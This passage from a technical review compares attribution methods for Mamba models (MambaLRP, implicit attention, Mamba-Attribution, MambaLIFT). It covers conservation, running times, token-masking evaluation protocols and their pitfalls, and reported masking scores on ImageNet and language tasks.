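| Decay factor held constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

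Under Gradient × Input, the second token's effect on the decay cancels its direct contribution of 0.5. Holding the decay constant keeps the direct contribution and restores the total.

Yet as long as $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second token is. Masking the second token would therefore change nothing, which matches its Gradient × Input score of zero but not the score of 0.5. By this standard, conservation can make an explanation less faithful. The example is artificial, though, and in practice the repair to the recurrence improved MambaLRP's masking scores more than either of the other two repairs.

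### Gradient × Input on a modified model

MambaLRP is easy to implement because it doesn't require separate code for the propagation rules. The implementation marks the relevant quantities as constant, which takes a short command in PyTorch, and then runs Gradient × Input on the modified model. This changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same.

Two further changes complete MambaLRP. One concerns Mamba's normalisation layers, which divide each vector by its typical size, so doubling the vector leaves the output almost unchanged. Multiplying the gradient by the input therefore gives a total near zero, and nearly all the relevance entering the layer is lost. Ali, Schnake and colleagues found the same problem in transformers and solved it by holding the divisor constant, and MambaLRP uses their solution.

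Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the LRP-γ rule for the convolutions in Vision Mamba. This rule gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. With their setting of γ = 0.25, the contributions of 5 and −3 from the earlier example become about 3.85 and −1.85. The total is still 2, but the opposing terms are smaller, which reduces noise. They tried the rule on several combinations of layers and kept the combination with the best masking score, which beat the plain rule by less than 1%.

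They then compared the summed relevance with the output score for Mamba-130M and ViM-S. The Gradient × Input sum was far from the score, while the MambaLRP sum was close, with biases accounting for the rest. Kakati and Puhan measured the error for two sizes of VMamba. The median was 82% to 86% of the output for Gradient × Input and 19% to 31% for MambaLRP. VMamba has more bias-like constants than ViM-S, so some of MambaLRP's error on VMamba comes from the architecture.

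### What conservation leaves open

Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because it can give different scores to networks that compute the same function in different ways. For example, suppose the output is $x_1 x_2$, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. A rule that holds the gate constant gives all 6 to $x_1$ if $x_2$ is the gate, and all 6 to $x_2$ if the roles are reversed. MambaLRP avoids this problem at the output gate by splitting relevance equally, which here gives 3 to each input. But inside S6 it still holds one factor of every product constant, so a token's score leaves out its effect on the decay.

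Kakati and Puhan's MambaLIFT also assigns relevance to the selection parameters. It divides the effect of each product among its factors, splitting the joint effect equally when both factors differ from their values for the reference image. In the two-token example, with zero as the reference, this gives 0.75 and 0.25, the same as Integrated Gradients.

On the smaller VMamba, the selection parameters received negative relevance in nine of the 14 blocks, while the content they act on received positive relevance in all 14. If other Mamba models behave similarly, holding the parameters constant leaves out a substantial part of the computation that counts against the predicted class.

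MambaLIFT's variants show that conservation does little to determine the relevance map. When Kakati and Puhan gave each joint effect to whichever factor changed last, the total stayed exact, but the new maps had a rank correlation of only 0.83 to 0.85 with the originals. Using the reference image's decay to carry relevance back through time also kept the total exact, but the correlation fell to 0.54. Changing the reference from the average colour to black lowered it to 0.11.

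Conservation is also a weak check on the code. Kakati and Puhan deliberately inserted an incorrect SiLU derivative that applied only where the input matched the reference. The totals were still correct, and only a separate comparison with the ordinary gradient caught the error.

### The link to implicit attention

Once the parameters of an S6 layer are constant, its implicit attention matrix is constant too. For one channel,

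$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, x_j \qquad\text{and so}\qquad x_j \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_{i,j}\, x_j .$$

Gradient × Input assigns input $j$ a share of output $i$ equal to the implicit attention entry times the input, $\alpha_{i,j} x_j$. The shares add up to $y_i$ because the implicit attention matrix reproduces the layer's output exactly. Ali, Schnake and colleagues earlier obtained the same form for transformers by holding the attention weights constant.

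To get from one output to the class score, multiply each share by the gradient of $f$ at that output and add up:

$$R(x_j) = \sum_{i \ge j} \alpha_{i,j}\, x_j \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i} .$$

MambaLRP computes this for every channel without forming the matrix. Both families therefore use the same weights and ignore how a token changes them, but they differ in the steps that follow.

| | Rollout | Mamba-Attribution | MambaLRP |
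|---|---|---|---|
| Input values | Not used directly | Not used directly | Multiply each weight |
| Gate | Left out, or included in $H$ | Enters through the gradient, and through $H$ if used | Receives half the relevance |
| Channels | Averaged | Averaged before multiplying by the gradient | Kept separate |
| Layers | Product of averaged matrices | Product of gradient-weighted averages | Backward pass through the network's own weights |
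| Negative scores | Kept in the formula | Set to zero | Kept |

Input values can reverse the ranking that the weights give. The near-reset example in the first section has weights of 0.09, 0.1 and 1. With inputs of 1, 1 and 0.5, the tokens' shares (weight times input) are 0.09, 0.1 and 0.5, so the third token ranks first by both weight and share. If the inputs are instead 10, 1 and 0.05, the shares become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05. This reverses the order, but a map of the weights alone wouldn't show the change.

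Compared with the implicit attention matrix $H$, MambaLRP's half-and-half rule for the gate shifts credit towards the token whose output it is explaining. The gate at position $i$ depends only on the token at that position, so half the relevance passing through the gate stays there. Suppose a gate value of 2 doubles the output in the example with inputs 1, 1 and 0.5, from 0.69 to 1.38. Holding the gate constant gives the three tokens shares of 0.18, 0.2 and 1, while MambaLRP gives them 0.09, 0.1 and 1.19.

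The larger difference is probably in how the methods combine layers. Rollout averages the channels before combining layers, which can cancel weights of opposite sign. MambaLRP follows each channel through the input and output projections, which $H$ leaves out, and sums the results only at the end. Contributions can still cancel in that sum, but by then the gradient has given each one the right sign for the class.

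MambaLRP also keeps negative scores, so it can rank a token that counts against the class below an irrelevant one. Mamba-Attribution may give both tokens the same score after clamping.

Pitorro and Treviso's vectors lie between the two families. They include the input values and the gate but not a backward pass through the network, although one variant does project onto the predicted word. They also approximate SiLU, because the convolution blends several tokens before the activation and SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. For example, if three tokens contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to a blend of 2, applying SiLU to each gives a total of 1.35, but the true value is 1.76. Holding the sigmoid constant, as MambaLRP does, splits the 1.76 exactly into 0.88, 0.44 and 0.44. The split is again exact because it ignores each token's effect on the sigmoid.

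### Running times

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues timed the methods on Mamba-130M, a 130-million-parameter language model, using short medical biographies and one A100 GPU. The fast kernels in the last column are Mamba's optimised code for running the recurrence on GPUs.

| Method | Seconds without fast kernels | Seconds with fast kernels |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.43 | 0.031 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.76 | 0.034 |
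| Attention rollout | 2.16 | not reported |
| Mamba-Attribution | 2.67 | not reported |
| Integrated Gradients | 22.81 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 22.98 | 0.98 |

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad took about 30 times as long as Gradient × Input because each used 30 gradient computations. MambaLRP was faster than the method it modifies, presumably because its backward pass skips everything it holds constant.

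Mamba-Attribution takes about six times as long as MambaLRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own version of the attention methods for language models, so a better implementation might narrow the gap. The fast kernels would probably widen the gap, since they speed up MambaLRP about 14-fold and never form the matrices that rollout and Mamba-Attribution need. MambaLRP has to store activations and gradients, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

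MambaLRP isn't always faster than Gradient × Input. On the smaller VMamba, Kakati and Puhan measured 0.056 seconds per image for MambaLRP and 0.027 for Gradient × Input. MambaLIFT took 3.17 seconds with its four reference images processed together, partly because it uses higher-precision arithmetic. Giving relevance to the selection parameters therefore took more than 50 times as long as holding them constant, at least in this implementation.

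## How the token-masking tests work

If a relevance map correctly identifies the tokens a model used, masking the top-ranked tokens first should change the output quickly, and masking the bottom-ranked ones first should change it slowly. Token-masking tests measure this difference. They require only a ranking and the ability to rerun the model, so they can compare attention maps with MambaLRP and the gradient methods.

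Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take the procedure from a 2017 paper by Samek, Binder and colleagues, who developed it for image classifiers. The image version is usually called pixel flipping.

### From a ranking to a score

For a single input, the test has five steps:

1. Compute the relevance map and rank the tokens.
2. Mask a fixed fraction of them, starting with the most relevant, by replacing each with something uninformative, such as a grey square.
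3. Run the model on the masked input and record its output.
4. Mask the next fraction and repeat until no tokens remain.
5. Plot the output against the fraction masked and take the area under the curve (AUC).

The map is computed from the original input and stays the same as tokens are masked. Positive perturbation masks the most relevant tokens first, so a good map produces a small area under the curve. Negative perturbation masks the least relevant tokens first, so a good map produces a large area.

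Suppose the output is a logit (a class score before the softmax) and the two orders give these values:

| Tokens masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Least relevant first | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the areas

$$
\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{pos}} &= 0.25\,(2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0.75 \\
A_{\text{neg}} &= 0.25\,(2 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 0) = 2.75 .
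\end{aligned}
$$

The first and last values count half because each borders only one interval. The combined score is

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{neg}} - A_{\text{pos}} = 2.0 .$$

A map with exactly the opposite ranking would swap the curves and score −2.0. A random ranking should average zero, because reversing a random order gives another random order. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested random rankings on all 13 of their model-dataset combinations, and the scores stayed within about 0.11 of zero.

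The test uses only how the relevance scores rank the tokens, so scores of 10, 2 and 1 produce the same curves as 3, 2 and 1. MambaLRP makes its relevance scores add up to the output, but this improves its test results only if it also improves the ranking.

The same relevance map can get different scores depending on whether the test ranks pixels by signed or absolute relevance. Kakati and Puhan use absolute relevance, which puts a pixel that strongly opposes the class near the top. Signed ranking would put it at the bottom. Masking such a pixel should raise the class score. With absolute ranking, this happens early in positive perturbation, when the curve is supposed to fall. With signed ranking, it happens early in negative perturbation, and the curve can rise above its starting value.

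### The protocols side by side

Two groups ran most of the tests on Mamba and made different choices. Ali and colleagues introduced the first protocol for implicit attention, and Wolf and colleagues kept it.

| Test | Order of masking | Output recorded | Range | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues; Wolf and colleagues, images | Both, reported separately | Top-1 accuracy | 10% to 90% of pixels | Low for positive, high for negative |
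| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Both, combined as ΔA | Logit of the predicted class | 0% to 100% in 11 steps | High |
| Activation, text | Restores the most relevant words first | Probability of the correct class | From no words to all | High |
| Pruning, text | Masks the least relevant words first | Squared change in the logits | From all words to none | Low |

Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the correct class gets the highest score.

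Ali et al. and Wolf et al. both use the two text tests, which replace masked words with an unknown-word marker. The activation score is the area under the activation curve (AUAC), and the pruning score is the area under the squared-error curve (AU-MSE). A caption in Wolf et al. reverses whether higher or lower scores are better, but their discussion follows the table.

For any given ranking, the activation and pruning tests run the model on the same series of inputs, although Ali and colleagues label activation "positive" and pruning "negative". Restoring the top 30% of the words gives the same text as masking the bottom 70%. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note a similar equivalence for images, so they report only masking.

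For example, reading the bottom row above from right to left gives an activation curve of 0, 2, 3, 4, 4 with the same area of 2.75. The squared changes for pruning are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 16, and their area is 3.25. The final point contributes 2.0 of this area, and that contribution would be the same for every map because the text is fully masked by then.

Both text tests measure whether the most relevant words are enough to reproduce the model's output. They don't measure whether the model needs those words, because neither test masks them while leaving the others in place. If a film review contains two equally damning sentences, a map that highlights only one of them could do well on both tests.

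Pruning also counts any change in the logit as an error. If masking an irrelevant-looking word raises the logit from 4 to 6, that adds a squared change of 4 to the pruning error, whereas the same rise would improve a map's score in negative perturbation.

### Why the scores have no common scale

Accuracy changes only when the top class changes. Suppose a classifier gives an image of a dog a logit of 10 for "dog" and 4 for "wolf". If masking halves the "dog" logit to 5, the prediction is still correct and accuracy stays the same. If the "wolf" logit then rises to 6, the prediction becomes incorrect, although the "dog" logit is still 5.

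Accuracy also depends on human labels. A photo that the model misclassifies counts as wrong from the start, so its explanation hardly affects the result. A test that tracks the predicted class includes the model's mistakes, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg recommend for testing faithfulness. The activation test also uses the correct class.

The ranges also differ. Starting at 10% omits the interval where a good map should cause the steepest fall, and stopping at 90% omits the last tenth of the image, where negative perturbation removes the pixels the map ranks highest.

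Logits have no fixed scale, even within one protocol. Adding a constant to every logit of a classifier doesn't change its ΔA, because both areas grow by the same amount, but doubling every logit doubles ΔA without changing any predicted class. A ΔA of 4 on one model therefore doesn't show that its explanations are better than those of another model with a ΔA of 2. Ali and colleagues similarly warn that their own scores are meant for comparing explanation methods on the same model.

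### Masked inputs are unfamiliar

Ordinary photos used to train a model rarely have half their pixels blacked out. If the model's output falls on such an image, the cause may be the missing information or the image's difference from the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masking as a control and found that both contribute. Text has the same problem, since a language model's training data may contain few unknown-word markers and even fewer passages full of them.

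This strangeness may affect some maps' scores more than others, because different maps produce different patterns of masking. Masking a tenth of a 224-by-224-pixel image removes about 5,000 pixels. A map that assigns relevance by patch, like those from implicit attention, removes roughly 20 whole patches and leaves most of the others intact. A map that scores individual pixels could scatter the same number over all 196 patches, altering about 26 pixels in each. The scattered masking makes the image look noisy, and the noise might lower the output even if those pixels carry little information.

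*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, describes a case where the early part of the curve was probably misleading. The curve for Integrated Gradients had by far the steepest initial fall, but then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, in which small changes to an image fool the network, and notes that LRP avoided them. The area under the curve doesn't show whether an early fall is of this kind or comes from removing real evidence.

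In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, which is to mask the highly ranked pixels in the training images as well and train a new model on them. Masked images are then familiar to the model, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compare eight rankings (including the random one) at nine partial levels of masking, so retraining ViM-S for each combination would take 72 training runs for positive perturbation alone. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* also warns that some evaluation strategies require too much computation to use.

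Retraining also means that the test measures the accuracy of a new model, while the map explains the original one. Suppose the original model recognises a bird by its beak, and the map correctly highlights the beak. With every beak masked, the new model can learn to use the feathers instead. Its accuracy then stays high, and the test wrongly lowers the map's score.

The shape of the masked area can leak information too. If a map outlines a bird and the test removes everything inside the outline, the hole is still shaped like a bird, and a retrained model can learn to recognise it. This makes a map that follows objects closely look worse in positive perturbation. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, discuss a similar leak without retraining, in which simple fills damage the prediction less when the masked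 regions follow the objects in a photo.

A vision transformer can drop masked patches from its input instead of replacing them. Blücher and colleagues found that dropping patches had much the same effect on a transformer's predictions as filling them with realistic content from a diffusion model. Dropping a patch is less neutral in Mamba, because it makes the patch's neighbours adjacent in the short convolution and removes a step of decay from the recurrence. Replacing a patch also has a side effect, because the replacement token may erase more or less of the information from earlier tokens than the original did.

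### The choice of fill

The results depend on what replaces the masked parts of the image. Ali and colleagues describe "blacking out patches". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use zeros, which represent the average ImageNet colour if masking comes after normalisation. Kakati and Puhan use the average ImageNet colour for their main test and a blurred version of the photo for a second one.

*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring in the segments of a photo. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less information from the classifier than using any single colour throughout. The difference grew with the number of segments, because smaller segments are often nearly one colour already.

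Blücher and colleagues tested how much such choices affect the ranking of explanation methods, using 100 ImageNet photos. They combined five fills, four sizes of masked region and two image classifiers into 40 set-ups, and ranked the same methods in each. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings under positive perturbation and 23 under negative perturbation. Three of the methods illustrate this variation. Saliency uses the size of the gradient, and the "other photo" fill copies pixels from a random training image.

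| Place | Positive, other photo | Negative, other photo | Positive, diffusion | Negative, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| Second | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| Third | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |

Integrated Gradients ranks either first or last, depending on the test set-up. Blücher and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted to promote a method could choose a set-up in which that method ranks first.

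Much of the disagreement between positive and negative perturbation tests has been traced to how the model responds to random masking. Let $R$ be the area under the curve of the model's output as tokens are masked in random order, and suppose the output is a probability, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Positive perturbation can improve on a random ranking by at most $R$, and negative perturbation by at most $1 - R$. With a gentle fill, $R$ might be 0.9. Even a random order then preserves most of the prediction, so negative perturbation has a range of only 0.1 to separate good maps from bad ones. With a harsh fill and an $R$ of 0.1, positive perturbation is limited to the same range.

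The combined score avoids this dependence because $R$ cancels:

$$\Delta A = (A_{\text{neg}} - R) + (R - A_{\text{pos}}) .$$

Across the 40 set-ups, the combined score produced only seven different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 with the combined score, compared with 0.011 for positive perturbation and 0.013 for negative perturbation. Samek and colleagues had discussed a similar measure in an appendix, but according to Blücher and colleagues the later literature didn't adopt it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite this work as their reason for using ΔA.

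This is a good reason to trust ΔA more than either area alone. It also affects how to read the image results. Ali and colleagues found that Mamba tended to have lower areas than a transformer in both orders, and they suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. If so, its $R$ is lower, which makes its positive scores look better and its negative scores look worse, regardless of the maps' quality.

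But ΔA doesn't correct for a bad fill. If masking any few patches destroys the prediction, both curves drop sharply and every map scores close to zero. Blücher and colleagues also compared rankings only on convolutional networks, so their results may not carry over fully to Mamba.

Kakati and Puhan's work on VMamba shows that the fill can still affect a close comparison. With the average colour, MambaLIFT had a significantly higher ΔA than MambaLRP on both model sizes. With blurring, they could establish only that MambaLIFT was no more than 0.10 worse on the smaller model and within 0.10 either way on the larger one. They had chosen the average colour as the main test in advance, so they didn't pick the more favourable fill afterwards. They also kept the 1,000 test images separate from those used to tune the method. In Blücher and colleagues' experiments, the order of similarly close methods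 still varied.

A fill can also favour a particular explanation method. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of masked regions. With few exceptions, these did best when they used the same fill as the test, though a different fill made them only modestly worse. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem because its baseline acts as a fill. Kakati and Puhan therefore ran it with both the average colour, which matched their main test, and the noise images that MambaLIFT uses as references.

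Choosing a fill by eye is risky, because a fill that looks unnatural to a person may be harmless to one network and disruptive to another. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture but different training. The standard one lost confidence quickly as average-coloured regions replaced parts of the photo, while the other kept predicting the right class even under heavy masking. The second network's training had included elaborate alterations of the images, which apparently taught it to ignore blank patches.

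### Redundant tokens

Neighbouring pixels share much of their information, and so do repeated words. Masking one of two duplicates may therefore leave the model's output unchanged, even when the model relies on the pair.

Suppose a model adds 4 to its output if at least one of two duplicate tokens, A1 and A2, is unmasked, and adds 1 if a third token, B, is unmasked. With no tokens masked, the output is 5. The table shows the output for three rankings of the tokens, from no tokens masked to all three.

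| Ranking | Masked from the top | Masked from the bottom | ΔA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | 5, 5, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 0.67 |
| A1, B, A2 | 5, 5, 4, 0 | 5, 5, 4, 0 | 0 |
| B, A1, A2 | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 5, 5, 1, 0 | −0.67 |

Masking the tokens one at a time would lead to the last ranking, since only B has any effect alone, but this ranking gets the worst ΔA. The cumulative test does better because it eventually removes both duplicates.

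The best ranking also depends on the order of masking. Positive perturbation gives the first ranking a better score, because putting both duplicates at the top makes the output fall quickly. Negative perturbation gives a better score to the second, which keeps one duplicate at the top and discards the other as unnecessary. Blücher and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hama and colleagues that the two measures have the same optimum when a model only adds up its inputs, but the model in this example doesn't. The activation and pruning tests follow the same sequence as negative perturbation, so they too can give a map a better score for ignoring a duplicate that the model uses.

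Masking larger regions reduces the problem, because duplicates are then more likely to disappear together. Blücher and colleagues group pixels into regions for this reason and average the relevance within each. This also removes the mismatch between maps that score pixels and maps that score patches. But the test no longer checks the ranking within a region, and duplicates that are far apart, such as two birds at opposite edges of a photo, remain a problem.

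Shapley values deal with redundancy more directly. In the example, A1 and A2 score 2 each and B scores 1, which leads to the first ranking. In Blücher and colleagues' final comparison, on a ResNet-50, Shapley values had the highest combined scores, between 0.40 and 0.47 depending on the fill, against 0.35 for LRP and 0.23 for Integrated Gradients. Blücher and colleagues used only 25 regions per photo and still sampled the combinations, because 25 regions have more than 33 million. The 196 patches in ViM-S have far more.

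## Token-masking results for vision and language models

Ali and colleagues ran the first masking tests on Mamba, using maps from the S6-only matrix. Wolf and colleagues, the same three researchers, repeated them with the full matrix $H$ and added a test of RWKV. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the S6-only maps with gradient methods and with MambaLRP. In both later papers, the researchers' own method did best.

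### The S6-only and full matrices on ImageNet

The image tests measure the model's accuracy on the ImageNet validation set as pixels are removed. In the table below, lower is better for positive perturbation, and higher is better for negative perturbation and for the difference. "Attribution" means Mamba-Attribution for Vision Mamba and Chefer and colleagues' original method for the transformer.

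| Map | Model and matrix | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | ViM, S6-only | 17.3 | 34.0 | 16.8 |
| Raw attention | ViM, full | 13.3 | 47.7 | 34.4 |
| Raw attention | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 20.1 |
| Rollout | ViM, S6-only | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 |
| Rollout | ViM, full | 12.8 | 50.0 | 37.2 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Attribution | ViM, S6-only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 23.0 |
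| Attribution | ViM, full | 11.4 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| Attribution | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 32.7 |

The difference is negative minus positive. It resembles ΔA, but it uses accuracy instead of a logit and covers only the range from 10% to 90% of pixels masked. Neither paper specifies whether its areas are averages over that range. An area of 51.3 means an average accuracy of 51% if they are and 64% if they aren't.

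The full matrix scores better than the S6-only matrix for every type of map and in both orders of masking. For attribution, it lowers the positive area by 5.3 points and raises the negative area by 11.7. Wolf and colleagues took the S6-only areas from the earlier paper, so the comparison assumes the set-up stayed the same. If it did, both sets of maps were tested with the same model and the same fill, so neither of these can explain the gap.

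The choice of matrix also affects the score more than the choice of method does. Raw attention, the crudest of the three methods, scores 34.4 with the full matrix, about 11 points more than the best S6-only map. The masking results don't show which of the added parts (the convolution, the activation or the gate) is responsible, because Wolf and colleagues removed ViM's parts one at a time only in their segmentation test.

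Gradients, by contrast, make almost no difference to the S6-only maps, where attribution scores 23.0 and rollout 23.1. Attribution leads by 2.8 points with the full matrix and by 9.8 on the transformer. One possible reason is that Mamba-Attribution averages the gradients and the attention over channels before multiplying them, which can cancel the information the gradients were supposed to add. Neither paper tests this by multiplying before averaging.

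Even the weakest map in the table does better than a random ranking, which would average zero, but a fixed map that favoured the centre of every photo would probably beat a random ranking too. The full matrix's lead over the S6-only matrix is harder to explain by centre bias, unless the full matrix favours the centre more strongly.

### Comparing Mamba with a transformer

ViM's S6-only areas tend to be lower than the transformer's in both masking orders, except for attribution under positive perturbation. Ali and colleagues therefore suggest that ViM may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and they propose repeating the tests with blurred ones.

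The full-matrix results make this explanation for the low negative areas less likely. ViM's negative area is 51.3 when pixels are removed in the order given by the full-matrix attribution map, higher than the transformer's 48.1. So ViM can tolerate blacked-out patches fairly well if those patches matter little to its prediction. The S6-only maps scored poorly under negative perturbation at least partly because they ranked useful patches too low.

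ViM could still be the more sensitive model. Masking both models in random order would settle this, but neither paper reports that for images.

Ali and colleagues also warn against using the scores to rank architectures. They write that the comparison is "not meant to say that model X is more explainable than model Y". Their aim was to show that Mamba's maps are about as useful as a transformer's. Wolf and colleagues are less cautious and say their maps outperform the transformer's.

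The warning seems right. Suppose one classifier recognises dogs from the face alone, and another recognises them equally well from the face, the paws or the tail. Masking the face first would ruin the first classifier's prediction but not the second's. The first would probably have a larger difference between its two areas, even if both maps were perfect. The gap between 40.0 for ViM and 32.7 for the transformer could therefore reflect differences in the models, the maps, or both.

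### Gradient and propagation methods on ViM-S

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues masked pixels in ImageNet photos and recorded ViM-S's logit for the predicted class. Their curves run from no masking to full masking, so ΔA is an average gap in logits. A score of 4.7 means the logit was on average 4.7 higher when the least relevant pixels were masked first than when the most relevant were masked first.

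| Method | ΔA on ViM-S |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.001 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 2.427 |
| Basic LRP | 2.548 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 |

Basic LRP uses the ordinary proportional rule for linear and convolution layers and holds the divisor constant in the normalisation layers. It lacks the rules that MambaLRP adds for Mamba.

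Gradient × Input does no better than chance here, but it does well on transformers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues ran the activation test on transformers with nine datasets of text, molecules and handwritten digits, and Gradient × Input beat rollout on eight of them. On film reviews it scored 0.920, against 0.738 for rollout and 0.673 for a random ranking. On ViM-S, rollout beats Gradient × Input, which fits the finding that parts of the Mamba block distort the gradient.

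Rollout and Mamba-Attribution both do much better than the pure gradient methods, so the implicit attention matrices contain useful information about which patches matter. Mamba-Attribution leads rollout by only 10%. These two S6-only maps also differed little in the accuracy-based test, so two research groups using different measures agree that class-specific gradients help little here.

MambaLRP leads by a wide margin, scoring 76% higher than Mamba-Attribution. For this comparison, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran the attention methods' original code, which uses the S6-only matrix, so the result doesn't cover the full matrix.

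The scattered masking from pixel-level maps probably doesn't explain the lead. Gradient × Input also scores individual pixels, and its ΔA is about zero. ΔA also subtracts the result for one masking order from the result for the other, so a disturbance that affects both equally cancels out.

Tuning can't explain the advantage over Mamba-Attribution either. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried eight combinations of layers for the LRP-γ rule, and all scored between 4.196 and 4.715. Even the worst beats Mamba-Attribution by more than 1.5 logits.

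### How much each MambaLRP rule contributes

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed MambaLRP's rules one at a time, replacing each with the ordinary gradient. They did this for ViM-S on ImageNet and for Mamba-130M on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the model labels as positive or negative.

| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP with all rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No rule for the SiLU activation | 1.943 | 4.618 |
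| No rule for the gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held constant instead of half-and-half | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No rule for the S6 recurrence | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The rule for the recurrence affects the score far more than the other rules. MambaLRP normally holds the decay, write and read parameters constant. Letting gradients flow through them reduces the score by 97% on ImageNet and 71% on SST-2. The drop may be larger on ImageNet because ViM-S processes 197 tokens per image, while SST-2's film-review sentences are much shorter.

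Ignoring a token's effect on these parameters produces better maps, but the effect may still matter. MambaLIFT gives relevance to these parameters, and it outscored MambaLRP and every other method in Kakati and Puhan's main test on VMamba. The plain gradient may measure the effect badly because a gradient describes tiny changes, while masking a token changes the parameters by a large amount.

In the gate results, conserving the total relevance does not guarantee a higher score. Holding the gate constant conserves the total but scores lower on both datasets than the plain gradient, which doubles it. The half-and-half rule also conserves the total and scores highest, so the score depends on how a rule divides the relevance between the two branches. The full matrix $H$ also holds the gate constant, which suggests that maps from $H$ might lose some accuracy at the gate.

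Basic LRP's scores are hard to reconcile with the ablation. It scored 2.548 on ImageNet, apparently without any of the three rules, while MambaLRP with only the recurrence rule removed scored 0.144. The scores on SST-2 follow the same pattern (0.877 and 0.577). Either repairing the activation and the gate without repairing the recurrence lowers the score, or basic LRP already treats the recurrence parameters as constants. The paper's description of basic LRP doesn't make clear which. The drop from 4.715 to 0.144 therefore shows that MambaLRP depends on the recurrence rule, but not how much the rule would improve another method.

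### Pretrained language models on science questions

For language, Ali and colleagues tested pretrained models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, without fine-tuning the models for the task. Wolf and colleagues then tested the full matrix on the two larger Mamba models. All the Mamba rows below use Mamba-Attribution, and the Pythia rows use a comparable method for transformers.

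| Model | Matrix | Activation | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.3B | S6-only | 0.915 | 1.765 |
| Mamba 1.3B | Full | 0.934 | 1.588 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Transformer attention | 0.909 | 1.832 |
| Mamba 2.8B | S6-only | 0.918 | 1.239 |
| Mamba 2.8B | Full | 0.939 | 1.082 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Transformer attention | 0.920 | 1.255 |
| Mamba-2 130M | Implicit attention | 0.872 | 2.456 |
| Mamba-2 790M | Implicit attention | 0.885 | 2.103 |

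Under the tests' definitions, higher activation scores and lower pruning scores are better, because a good map restores the correct answer's probability early in the activation test and keeps changes in the logits small in the pruning test. Ali, Schnake and colleagues, whose version of the tests both papers follow, interpret the scores the same way. The caption for the full-matrix results reverses both directions, although an arrow in the same table gives the correct one for activation.

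On this reading, the full matrix does better on both tests at both model sizes. It raises activation by about 2% and lowers the pruning error by 10% for the smaller model and 13% for the larger one. The activation gain is small compared with the effect of other design choices. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the full matrix adds 0.019 to activation, while setting negative products to zero added 0.159. However, a score near 0.93 leaves less room for improvement.

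The score of 0.934 is hard to judge in absolute terms because neither paper reports a random ranking's score on ARC-Easy. In the nine transformer experiments of Ali, Schnake and colleagues, random rankings scored from 0.324 to 0.673 for activation and from 1.92 to 69.82 for pruning. An explanation method can also do worse than a random ranking. On the handwritten digits, rollout had a pruning error of 115.2, compared with 69.82 for the random ranking.

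The larger Mamba model has a much lower pruning error than the smaller one (1.239 against 1.765 with the S6-only matrix), but Pythia's error falls with size by almost the same proportion, from 1.832 to 1.255. Larger models probably score lower whatever the explanation method, perhaps because of the scale of their logits or their response to missing words, so Mamba's lower error may not mean that its maps improve with size.

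For context, Ali and colleagues included the Pythia models, which are transformers similar in size to the Mamba models and were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. They consider a direct comparison between methods for different architectures "not meaningful", yet they make one when they conclude that their method performs comparably to established transformer methods. It is safer to conclude that the scores give no sign of Mamba's maps failing where a transformer's succeed.

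The Mamba-2 results are even harder to draw conclusions from. Ali and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the models' smaller size, which is plausible, but they did not test an original Mamba model of the same size on this task. They also tried only one explanation method on Mamba-2. A masking score is informative mainly when compared with another method's score on the same model, so these two rows show little more than that the method runs on Mamba-2. Wolf and colleagues derive a full matrix for Mamba-2, with an extra factor for its normalisation layer, but report no masking scores for it. According to Pitorro and Treviso, MambaLRP is defined only for the original Mamba.

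### Mamba models fine-tuned for classification

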